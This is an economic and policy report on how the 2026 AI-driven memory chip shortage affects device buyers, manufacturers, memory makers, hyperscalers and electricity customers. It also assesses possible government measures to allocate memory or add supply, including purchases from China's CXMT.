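IDC's forecasts imply that the world will buy 25% fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025 but spend 13% more on them. Spending would rise from about $577 billion to $650 billion.

Cheap phones account for more than all of the decline. Baburajan K reports that IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 and well below its previous forecast of 285 million. Phones under $100 are most at risk. Makers shipped 173 million of them in 2025, and Popal and colleagues say they face "an existential crisis".

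Lower phone sales don't always mean that fewer people have phones. If everyone replaced their phone every four years instead of every three, sales would fall by 25% and nobody would have to give up their phone. Some people will also buy second-hand. People buying their first smartphone and people whose old one breaks have the fewest options.

Poorer regions will lose more sales. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (May 2026) forecast these changes in phone shipments for the year.

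| Region | Change in shipments, 2026 (May forecast) |
|---|---|
| Middle East and Africa | −23% |
| Asia Pacific without Japan and China | −14% |
| North America | −6.3% |

IDC also blamed the war between the United States and Iran for the fall in the Middle East and Africa, so memory doesn't explain all of it. By August, IDC expected shipments to emerging markets as a whole to drop by more than 20%. Sales of the cheapest phones had already more than halved in India, and Africa is even more exposed because it depends heavily on phones under $200.

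The same shortage also costs poorer buyers a larger share of their income. The $30 rise that Counterpoint expected for cheap phones is six days' income for someone who earns $150 a month, while a $200 rise on a flagship is little more than one day's income for someone who earns $5,000 a month. People who can't afford a smartphone can still use a basic phone to call, text and, in many African countries, send money, but they lose access to most of the internet.

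PC buyers face a similar squeeze. IDC forecasts 227 million PCs in 2027, which Gangwar says would be the lowest total since 2005. Companies and schools can often keep old computers for another year, which postpones the cost but leaves them with slower machines.

### Device makers and their suppliers

The shortage has widened the gap between premium brands and makers of cheaper devices (Li, July 2026, *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers*). Phone shipments fell 6.7% in the second quarter of 2026, but Samsung and Apple gained market share (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026*).

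Apple is likely to gain market share. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments 15.8%, which would give Apple about 26% of the market. Apple would still sell fewer phones, so it would be doing better than its rivals rather than profiting from the shortage. Xiaomi, which sells many cheaper phones, is cutting production in the last quarter of 2026 to protect its profits, according to TrendForce research cited by Baburajan K.

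Companies that supply other phone parts lose sales too. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, forecasts that shipments of mobile processors will fall by nearly 20% in 2026. On top of the higher cost of memory, phone makers are paying more for processors and for the small capacitors that steady the current in a circuit. Those higher prices may make up for some of the suppliers' lost volume.

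Samsung makes both memory and devices, so its results show both sides of the shortage. The 2026 figures come from *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실* (박, 2026).

| Samsung division | Sales, Q3 2026 | Operating profit, Q3 2026 | Operating profit, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 147.1 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion) | 7.0 trillion won |
| Devices | 52.1 trillion won | −0.8 trillion won (−$0.6 billion) | 3.5 trillion won |

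Samsung's device division sold 8% more than a year earlier and still made a loss. Over the first nine months of 2026, its sales rose by more than 9 trillion won while its operating profit fell by about 10 trillion won, according to *매출 9조 늘고 영업익 10조 줄었다...노태문 DX의 9개월* (전, 2026). Memory was the main new cost, though raw materials and shipping also became more expensive. The loss would have been larger if Samsung had not sold more foldable and other expensive phones.

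Samsung's shareholders have little reason to object to higher memory prices. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the company's quarterly profit fell by 4.3 trillion won in devices but rose by 99.5 trillion won in chips. When its phone business pays more for Samsung's own memory, the money stays within the company. Xiaomi and Transsion have no chip division to offset what they lose on phones.

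### Memory makers and South Korea

Samsung's total operating profit was almost nine times its level a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). 고 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 107조 벌었는데···이익 99% 반도체 쏠림* that memory sales rose 427% to 140.7 trillion won and that chips brought in 99% of the profit. Samsung's other chip businesses lost money, so memory must have earned more than the chip division's total of 106.5 trillion won. Memory's operating margin was therefore at least 75% after the costs of production, research, sales staff and equipment depreciation.

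SK hynix earned an operating profit of $62.8 billion in the same quarter, bringing the two Korean companies' total to about $140 billion. These profits also include earnings from NAND flash memory.

Shareholders are the clearest winners. Samsung reportedly plans to return up to 110 trillion won ($82 billion) to them. Foreign investors have long owned about half of Samsung's shares, so a large part of this money will leave South Korea.

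Governments take a share too. Samsung's net income was 75.1 trillion won, 32 trillion ($24 billion) less than its operating profit, and most of the difference is probably tax.

Workers at SK hynix have done very well. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay 10% of its annual operating profit as bonuses and to remove the cap on individual payments. Under that formula, the third quarter of 2026 alone would add about $6.3 billion to the bonus pool, or nearly $180,000 per person if divided equally among roughly 35,000 employees.

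The boom has also transformed South Korea's exports. Samsung and SK hynix together took 66.5% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter, or about $128 billion. South Korea's exports of all goods averaged about $177 billion a quarter in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SK hynix makes some of its DRAM in China, but they show how much the country now earns from a single product and how much it could lose if the price fell.

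### Hyperscalers and the people who finance them

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on course to invest $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, according to *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (Rugaber, 2026). By October, their plans totalled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025.

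Higher memory prices account for part of the increase, so each dollar buys less computing power than it otherwise would. Memory now makes up 40–50% of the cost of the parts in an AI processor, according to Matsuoka. If it makes up 45%, a further doubling of memory prices would raise the cost of the parts by 45%.

Companies that bought their equipment before the price rise have an advantage. Matsuoka compares the cost of moving a petabyte of data from memory to processor, which largely determines the cost of running a language model. It is about $0.174 with new equipment bought in 2026, including the purchase price, and $0.054 with older Nvidia H100 processors that the owner has already paid off. Owners of old equipment always have some advantage, but the shortage has made it larger. They can also rent out their equipment. Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus 1 data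 centre, which has more than 200,000 processors.

Hyperscalers have committed to spending far more than this year's budgets. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had more than $3 trillion in future commitments, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. The Next Web also reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. Such a company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

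Shareholders and lenders carry much of the risk. If AI earns less than hyperscalers expect, their profits and share prices will fall. Lenders to the largest companies have some protection, because those companies also make money from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. Lenders to smaller companies that only rent out AI processors have much less.

New data centres may have little margin for error. In Matsuoka's model, use of AI would have to roughly double every year for four years to keep them solvent if the planned buildout goes ahead and engineers cut the data moved per token (a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes) by 30% a year. If efficiency improved by only 15% a year, use would need to grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Customers would also have to keep paying high prices for the best models. These results depend on uncertain assumptions about future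 prices, and Matsuoka puts the probability of a crash at 25%.

The gains from AI shares have gone mainly to rich households. The richest 10% of American households own almost 90% of the country's shares and mutual funds, and the S&P 500 index rose 80% between November 2022 and late July 2026, according to Horwich. Some of those gains have since disappeared. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reports.

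### Electricity bills

Data centres can also raise electricity bills for people who never buy a new device. Rugaber reports that US electricity prices rose 5.9% in the year to May 2026, compared with about 2% a year in early 2025. In February Goldman Sachs forecast increases of 6% in both 2026 and 2027. For a household that pays $150 a month, an increase of 6% instead of 2% adds $72 a year. Data centres probably cause only part of that, because utilities are also replacing old power lines and paying for fuel.

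The most direct estimate covers PJM, the electricity market that serves Washington, DC, and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centres added about $23 billion to the cost of the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, nearly half of the total. Spread over the three years those auctions cover, this is about $115 a year for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay much of it. The estimate includes ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and some that companies have yet to build.

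A new data centre's effect on electricity bills varies because it strains some grids more than others. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) emphasises the mix of power plants, limits on transmission lines, and when and where the extra demand occurs. Where power is already scarce, a data centre can force a utility to run expensive plants and build new ones. Where there is plenty of spare capacity, it can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Regulators also decide whether the data centre or other customers pay for new power lines.

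Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and projections cited by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put their share at 9–17% by 2030. Electricity bills may therefore keep rising after memory prices peak.

### The people who use AI

More than a billion people use AI, many of them without paying, because the main chatbots have free versions. A standard paid plan has typically cost about $20 a month in the United States. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of a plan that normally costs 399 rupees (less than $5) a month. Investors cover much of the cost of free use, so some of the money they put into AI already benefits ordinary users.

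Many of these users also pay more for devices, but the extra cost is often small compared with what they might gain. The laptop in the earlier example became $142 more expensive if its maker passed on only the added cost of memory, which is about $2.40 a month over five years. Someone who finds a free chatbot worth $5 a month would still be better off.

That comparison is biased in AI's favour, because chatbots were already popular before the shortage. A fairer one would count only how much better or cheaper chatbots have become because of the memory that data centres have bought since late 2025, but nobody has a good estimate of that.

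People who rarely use AI still pay more for laptops and get little in return. Someone who can't afford a smartphone loses access to free AI services along with the rest of the internet. People who keep an old phone can still use chatbots, which run in data centres and work well enough on old devices.

Businesses may gain more than households. Horwich reports that nearly 90% of companies told the consultancy McKinsey in 2025 that they were using AI. If AI makes them more productive, competition should eventually pass some of the benefit to customers through lower prices. But economy-wide figures don't yet show a productivity gain, and shoppers are already paying more for devices.

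### What a fall in AI spending would do

A fall in AI spending would make memory cheaper, but it would not simply reverse everyone's gains and losses.

| Group | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and laptop buyers | Cheaper devices, after a delay | Jobs or income, if the economy weakens |
| Device makers | Cheaper memory and more sales of cheap models | Losses on expensive stock and fixed contracts |
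| Memory makers | Few, apart from less pressure to expand | Most of today's exceptional profits |
| Hyperscalers | Cheaper equipment and lower capital spending | Income from data centres they have already built or leased |
| Shareholders and lenders | Few, apart from those who bet on a fall | Lower share prices and some unpaid loans |
| Electricity customers | Less competition for power | A share of the cost of plants and lines nobody needs |
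| AI users | Lower prices if data centres compete for customers | Fewer free services if investors stop paying for them |

Small buyers on the spot market would benefit first from a fall in prices. Customers with long-term agreements might have to wait, because many of these agreements limit how far or how fast prices can fall. These limits would reduce the effect on memory makers, but only if customers honoured the agreements. A company that no longer needed the chips might rather lose its deposit than buy them. The agreements also cover only part of each maker's sales, and the price of the rest could fall quickly, as memory prices did in 2018–19.

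If memory prices fell, shoppers could still wait many months for cheaper devices, because manufacturers would first use up the expensive memory they had already bought. IDC's analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). NAND prices have weakened recently, but so far this has reversed very little of their earlier rise.

A severe crash could also leave shoppers with less money to spend. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed estimates that households spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. If the effect works equally in reverse, a $10 trillion fall in US households' share wealth would reduce their spending by about $300 billion a year. Rich households would make most of the cuts, but some workers at the businesses they buy from would lose income and might then be unable to afford even a cheaper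 phone.

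## Can regulation direct memory to end users

Some US politicians and trade groups want the government to influence who gets memory during the shortage. As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have ordered memory makers to set chips aside for consumer devices. The US government has little power over the factories, which are mainly in South Korea and elsewhere in Asia. The two congressional letters that come closest to asking for such an order concern carmakers and American AI companies rather than people buying phones or laptops.

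### What Washington has heard

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 14 April 2026. The press release, *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026, Office of Senator Bernie Moreno), says the restriction should last until American carmakers have all they need. In the letter itself, Moreno asks the Commerce Department to work with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix so that the car industry is "fully supplied", but he does not request a restriction on sales abroad. Officials could attempt what he asks by persuasion alone.

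Moreno warned that car plants in Ohio could stop as early as May for lack of memory chips. By June Micron had signed long-term agreements with nine smaller automotive customers, though there is no evidence that the letter influenced these agreements. Phone and laptop buyers would gain nothing from Moreno's request, and could be worse off if the extra chips for cars came out of device makers' supply.

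John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, had written to Lutnick in January about a new rule on exports of advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient and that the sale won't delay any American customer's order. Moolenaar argues in the letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that the DRAM shortage may make it impossible to certify this, because the HBM in each exported H200 could have gone to an American buyer. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.

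Cancelling all those orders would free little memory for consumers. Each H200 holds 141 gigabytes of HBM, so two million hold 282 million gigabytes. The same wafers could yield about three times as much conventional DRAM, or roughly 850 million gigabytes. The world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter paid for about 12.7 billion gigabytes at that quarter's average price. At that rate, the cancelled orders would free less than 2% of a year's output. Moolenaar wanted the HBM to go to American AI companies anyway.

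Others have described an allocation problem without proposing an allocation rule. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the same committee, asked Lutnick in a July letter how he would respond to the trade associations' concerns about electronics prices. The letter mainly criticises the administration for reportedly delaying chip factory subsidies (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats, 2026). *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* (Tews, 2026) calls the shortage "fundamentally a resource allocation issue", but recommends a formal inquiry and a review of whether the CHIPS Act is meeting its aims.

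A government that wanted to go further would have five main instruments.

| Instrument | Requested in these letters? | Basis in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | No | Defense Production Act, for national defence |
| Export limits | In Moreno's headline; Moolenaar wants strict use of the existing rule | Export control law, which centres on security and foreign policy |
| Reserved quotas | No, though the associations want enough capacity for every sector | Defense Production Act in narrow circumstances, otherwise a new law |
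| Price caps | No | A new law |
| Charge on data centre memory | No | A new law |

Each has to pass the same practical tests. The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that the US government acts alone.

| Instrument | Works on Korean factories? | Moves chips to consumer devices? | Risk of resale | Harm to investment | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | No | Yes, for the orders covered | Moderate | Small if brief | Moderate |
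| Export limits | No | Slightly, at best | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Reserved quotas | No | Yes, if larger than existing sales | High if the chips are cheap | Small if brief | High if they favour one country |
| Price caps | Only for sales in the US | Probably not | High | Large if lasting | Low |
| Charge on data centre memory | Yes, through their customers | Slightly | Low | Small | Low |

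### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president the strongest power over who gets scarce goods. An agency can attach a priority rating to a contract for an approved programme. The contractor must fill that order before its unrated ones, and passes the rating on to its suppliers. If the army bought radios under a rated contract, the radio maker would put the rating on its own order for memory chips. The memory maker would then have to fill that order before a hyperscaler's unrated one. The Act also protects a company from damages when a rated order makes it late for another customer.

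Consumer devices don't fit easily into this system. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules defines national defence as military and energy production, space, stockpiling and directly related activities, along with emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. A broadband company could argue that its routers are critical infrastructure, but a laptop maker would struggle to do the same. The owner of an AI data centre could probably make a better case than either. The Act could therefore move memory away from consumers as easily as towards them.

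Presidents have stretched the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence before. In May 2022 Joe Biden used the Act to make suppliers fill infant formula makers' orders for ingredients before those of other customers, after the closure of a large factory led to shortages. Doing the same for memory in consumer electronics would be harder to justify, because most people can wait a year to buy a laptop, whereas parents need formula immediately.

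The Act also lets the president allocate materials, which could in principle include reserving memory for consumer devices. But its text on govinfo forbids using this power to control general distribution in the civilian market unless the president makes two findings, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that defence needs cannot be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Memory may meet the first condition but probably fails the second, because data centres' purchases are causing the hardship and the armed forces need few chips by comparison.

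These powers may lapse within days. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft for a stopgap budget law, extended them from 30 September 2026 to 11 December. The president signed the stopgap at the start of September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not passed another extension by 30 November. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse.

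A House bill would extend the Act by five years but limit the president's use of priority orders to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, the Congressional Research Service reports. Under the bill, a president would have to declare the memory shortage a national emergency before issuing priority orders for laptops.

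The Trump administration recently used the Defense Production Act to try to lower a consumer price, though by providing money rather than issuing orders. In October it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The administration said the funding would make fuel cheaper, but experts were sceptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

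### Factories outside American control

Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS. It earns 20.6% of the world's DRAM revenue, so American factories make about 0.4% of the world's DRAM. Keeping all of that in the country would barely affect phones and laptops. It could help carmakers somewhat more, because Micron's factory in Virginia makes the older chips that many cars use.

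Micron is based in Idaho, so officials might order it to supply American customers from its factories in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore. It is unclear how far the Act would support this, and the host governments could object. Samsung and SK hynix make most of their memory in South Korea, where an American priority order has no force.

The US government can still bargain with the Korean companies. It can threaten tariffs, withhold subsidies or refuse licences for the American equipment they use in their Chinese factories. In early 2026, US industrial policy was expected to press both companies to take part in American chipmaking, according to EMSNow's *Will Trump’s new industrial policy make a tough global memory chip shortage*. Officials could use the same pressure to seek a promise to supply device makers, but they would then have to give up something else they wanted from the companies, such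 as a factory.

### Reserving a tenth of one maker's output

South Korea's government could, for example, require Samsung to reserve 10% of its DRAM for consumer devices. Samsung earns 37.8% of the world's DRAM revenue. If its share of output is similar, the reserve would be about 3.8% of the world's DRAM, or 480 million gigabytes a quarter. That is enough for 40 million phones with 12 gigabytes each.

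Data centres take an estimated 50–70% of memory, so consumer devices might get about 30%, with cars, factories and networks using the rest. On that assumption, Samsung's reserve would increase the world supply of memory for consumer devices by up to 13%.

| Maker that reserves 10% | Reserve as a share of world DRAM | Maximum increase in consumer supply |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 3.8% | 13% |
| SK hynix | 2.9% | 10% |
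| Micron | 2.1% | 7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 29% |

The real increase would be smaller, and could be zero. Samsung almost certainly already sells more than 10% of its DRAM to phone and PC makers, so the rule would have an effect only if it required 10% on top of existing sales. Regulators would then have to estimate how much Samsung would have sold them without the rule, which would get harder every quarter.

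AI companies would also try to replace the chips they lost. If Samsung offered phone makers more chips at the going price, the phone makers could buy fewer from SK hynix and Micron, and hyperscalers could buy those chips instead. Consumer devices would end up with no more memory than before if every customer could already buy as much as it wanted at that price, but many device makers can't today, so they would probably keep some of the extra chips. If hyperscalers replaced half of what they lost, Samsung's reserve would increase consumer supply by about 6%. A quota on all three makers would be harder to get around.

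Memory makers could switch most of their output to consumer devices. Laptops and many servers use the same DDR5 chips, so memory makers could redirect finished chips within weeks. Moving wafers from HBM to DDR5 takes a few months, because wafers already in production have to be finished first. Device makers would gain about three gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM that AI companies lost, but some of the expensive equipment for stacking and testing HBM would stand idle.

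Contracts are a larger obstacle than the chips. SK hynix has promised more than half its capacity in 2027 and 2028 to customers with long-term agreements, many of which include deposits. A government could apply the quota only to uncommitted output, but carmakers, small manufacturers and makers of network equipment depend on that output too. Overriding the agreements would protect those buyers' supply, but courts would have to decide who should compensate the hyperscalers.

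### Cheap chips and who keeps the saving

A company that receives memory below the market price can make money by reselling it. The 16 gigabytes of memory in a laptop cost about $240 more on the spot market in late November than at the third quarter's average price. A manufacturer that paid the third-quarter price could make that much by reselling the chips instead of building the laptop, far more than it would usually earn on a cheap model. Regulators could require it to account for each chip, but to check, they would have to inspect factories in several countries.

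If reserved chips were sold at the market price, buyers would have little reason to resell them, but the reservation would do nothing directly to make phones cheaper. Selling them below the market price would help manufacturers first, and shoppers would benefit only if competition or another rule made manufacturers pass on the saving.

Price caps don't determine who gets the chips either. If a government capped the price of all memory, chipmakers would still choose among their customers, and they already favour hyperscalers. A cap on consumer memory alone would be worse for consumers, because makers could earn more by selling the same DDR5 to data centres.

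The Defense Production Act originally included a power to set price ceilings, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a US budget watchdog. Richard Nixon later had temporary powers over prices, which ended in 1974. An American cap today would need a new law, and Samsung could respond by selling more memory in other countries.

### A charge on data centre memory

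A charge on memory installed in data centres would make it more expensive for their operators, who would then buy less and leave more for everyone else. The government wouldn't need authority over foreign factories, because it can tax equipment installed within its borders wherever the chips come from. Officials also wouldn't have to decide which device makers deserved more memory.

Hyperscalers respond weakly to price, so the charge would shift little memory to device makers. Suppose data centres buy 60% of all memory, total supply is fixed, and every country charges data centres 20% of the price of the memory they buy. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.2 for data centres and −1 for device makers, the price excluding the charge falls by about 4%. Device makers then buy about 4% more memory. Data centres pay about 15% more per unit, including the charge, and buy about 3% less.

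At the third quarter's level of sales, the charge would also raise roughly $22 billion a quarter, which governments could spend to help people who can't afford a phone. That spending could help consumers more than the extra chips would. A charge in the United States alone would raise less and encourage companies to build data centres abroad. It would also be hard to pass because both parties want the country to lead in AI. In the NCTA letter, even the trade associations that complained about the shortage describe AI as important for "U.S. tech leadership".

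### Investment and retaliation

A small, brief quota would probably do little to discourage investment. If Samsung had to sell 10% of its memory at half price, its memory revenue would fall by 5%. At an operating margin of 75%, its profit from memory would fall by about 7%, leaving plenty of money for new factories. SEMI's warning against interventions that distort capacity decisions is more convincing if companies expect the quota to grow or to return in every future shortage.

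Rules that favour one country's buyers would be the most likely to provoke retaliation from other countries. World trade rules generally forbid limits on exports but allow temporary ones to address critical shortages of essential products. A country that used this exception for laptop memory could expect a challenge, and its trading partners might retaliate before a ruling.

The Dutch government had a similar experience in 2025 with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes cheap chips for cars. At the end of September, it used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control of important decisions at the company, aiming to protect Europe's chip supply. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which made that supply less secure for several weeks. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended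 its order in November.

A dispute over memory chips could do similar damage because no country makes the whole product. South Korea depends on American, Japanese and Dutch equipment, and American data centres depend on Korean memory.

### Two earlier attempts

The US government has influenced foreign memory makers before, through a 1986 agreement with Japan that aimed to raise prices. American chipmakers had complained that Japanese companies were selling DRAM below cost, and several of the American companies, including Intel, had stopped making it. Under the agreement, the Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from its costs. Japan's trade ministry monitored exports and pressed companies to cut production. In 1987 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronics because it thought Japan was not keeping to the deal.

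By 1988 American computer makers were short of memory and paying much more for it. Apple raised the price of some Macintosh computers that September, then lost sales and was left with expensive chips when memory prices fell. The agreement was only partly to blame. Demand for computers had recovered, and chipmakers were also struggling to switch to a new generation of chip. But production cuts and price floors left the industry less able to respond.

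The agreement affected Japanese factories only because Japan's government pressured their owners. It also harmed American computer makers to help American chipmakers. A quota for consumer devices would involve a similar conflict between device makers and AI companies, many of them American.

In 2021 governments tried to persuade chipmakers to supply more chips to carmakers, which had cancelled orders early in the pandemic and then couldn't get enough when sales recovered. Germany, Japan and the United States asked Taiwan for help, and Taiwan's economy ministry took the request to its chipmakers. TSMC, the largest, said it would raise its output of microcontrollers, the small control chips that cars need, by about 60% from 2020. The shortage still lasted into 2023. In September 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners forecast that it would reduce vehicle production by 7.7 million that year.

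The US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for data on stocks and orders, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if they refused. Samsung and SK hynix replied but withheld details about their customers. The department found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Officials learned from the data where the shortage was worst, but they couldn't quickly fix its main cause, a lack of factory capacity.

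Helping carmakers get chips in 2021 was easier than helping device buyers get memory would be now. Car chips brought in only about 4% of TSMC's revenue, so it could make many more of them without taking much capacity from other customers. Consumer devices use a much larger share of the world's memory. If they get 30% of all DRAM, increasing their supply by 60% would take another 18% of the world's output from other buyers.

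### What other governments could do

If a chip shortage is declared a crisis, the EU Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission to require certain factories to prioritise orders for critical sectors, such as health and energy. The power mainly covers factories that accepted this obligation in return for public support or special status. It would be little use in this shortage, because Europe makes almost no DRAM or NAND and consumer electronics is not one of the critical sectors.

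Japan subsidizes chip factories, including Micron's in Hiroshima, on the condition that companies keep producing for at least ten years and are ready to increase output when supply is tight. These conditions could increase the total supply of memory, but they don't reserve any for consumers. Taiwan also has large Micron factories, and could try the persuasion it used in 2021. India has a Micron plant that assembles and tests memory but no factory that makes DRAM wafers, so it has much less memory to allocate.

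China has authority over its own memory makers and has intervened against high chip prices before. In 2018 it opened an antitrust investigation into Samsung, SK hynix and Micron after DRAM prices rose steeply. Prices began to fall later that year, mainly because demand weakened. In 2021 it fined three distributors of car chips a total of 2.5 million yuan (about $390,000) for excessive markups. Such fines can deter traders from exploiting a shortage, but they don't increase the supply of chips.

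South Korea has memory chip factories and could use its Price Stabilisation Act, which allows the government to direct the supply of scarce goods. The government used it for face masks in 2020, when it required manufacturers to sell first half and later 80% of their output through approved channels and banned most exports. Pharmacies checked identity documents and sold each person two masks a week, which limited resale.

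Memory would be much harder to ration in this way, because manufacturers build it into devices in many countries before consumers buy it. South Korea also has little reason to try, because it exports most of its memory. An order to favour consumer devices would reduce the income of its two largest chipmakers, mainly for the benefit of shoppers abroad.

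## Can policy add supply or offset the cost

Governments can also try to increase memory supply, help people pay for devices or reduce demand, while leaving memory makers to choose their own customers. Buying from China may be the quickest way for American device makers to get more memory, but US officials object on security grounds.

### How much memory China makes

CXMT started in Hefei in 2016 with government funding and is now the fourth-largest DRAM maker. According to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026), CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, more than seven times as much as a year earlier, and its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9%. At the world average price, that revenue would pay for about 1.2 billion gigabytes of DRAM. Chen also cites a Counterpoint estimate that YMTC, a NAND maker in Wuhan, supplied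 16.5% of the NAND shipped in the second quarter, compared with 14% in other reports.

CXMT doesn't sell its chips cheaply. Its gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5%, according to 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. That is higher than the 81% Micron forecast for the spring. AI is also changing what CXMT makes. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* (2026) reports that the company earned more from server memory than from phone memory for the first time. It has signed long-term agreements with several large customers, according to Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

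By July 2026 CXMT was expanding towards 350,000 wafers a month, according to Li (2026), in *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*. Morgan Stanley estimates that it could reach 500,000 by 2028, about 15% of the world's DRAM capacity. CXMT wants 30% of the market by 2030 but has trouble getting advanced chipmaking tools, according to Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*. The company also says its latest production process yields at least 50% more chips per wafer than the previous one, which would let it raise output without new buildings.

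### Whether American companies may buy it

Apple has tested CXMT's DRAM in iPhones and MacBooks, according to *Apple tests CXMT memory chips as shortage, price pressures persist* (Lee, 2026). The company proposes to use the chips in products it sells in China, and has asked the US government to assure it that later sanctions won't cut off the supply. Dell and HP are also evaluating CXMT's memory, according to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026).

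No US rule stops Apple from buying standard memory chips from the Chinese companies YMTC and CXMT, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*. YMTC is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to it, including technical information. CXMT is not on the list, but Apple would need a licence to share product information with either company. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, says memory needs little customisation, so Apple may have little to share. The Pentagon calls both companies Chinese military companies, but that label doesn't ban commercial purchases. CXMT is suing to have the label removed, according to Wang (2026) in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*.

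In July 2026 John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, a Democratic member of the House, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to begin adding CXMT to the Entity List. They also proposed banning American companies from buying Chinese memory for AI systems, data centres, federal computers and critical infrastructure, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). The proposed ban does not mention ordinary phones or laptops, although they oppose Chinese memory exports in general. Later that month a group of senators from both parties went further and asked Apple to promise not to use the chips in any device, including those for the Chinese market.

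In a letter of 22 July from the Democratic side of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), Ro Khanna asked whether the Commerce Department planned to let companies buy from CXMT, and how it would deal with the risks. He also asked whether the department was delaying or cancelling factory subsidies, or demanding shares in the companies receiving them. Khanna worries that a shortage of American and Korean memory will push device makers towards Chinese suppliers.

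The government has so far neither banned nor approved the purchases. Lutnick said in August that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple buying Chinese memory and that he had told the company so. But in June the administration had held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026). As of 12 November, it had not added any companies to the list for more than a year. That day Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market.

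### Security and the price of memory

The main security argument is about dependence on China. Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that Apple's purchases would help a state-backed company become a global competitor even if every chip stayed in China. In a letter quoted in *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, senators wrote that once Apple has approved a part, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". Moolenaar and Whitesides fear that subsidised Chinese chips would then drive Western makers out of business.

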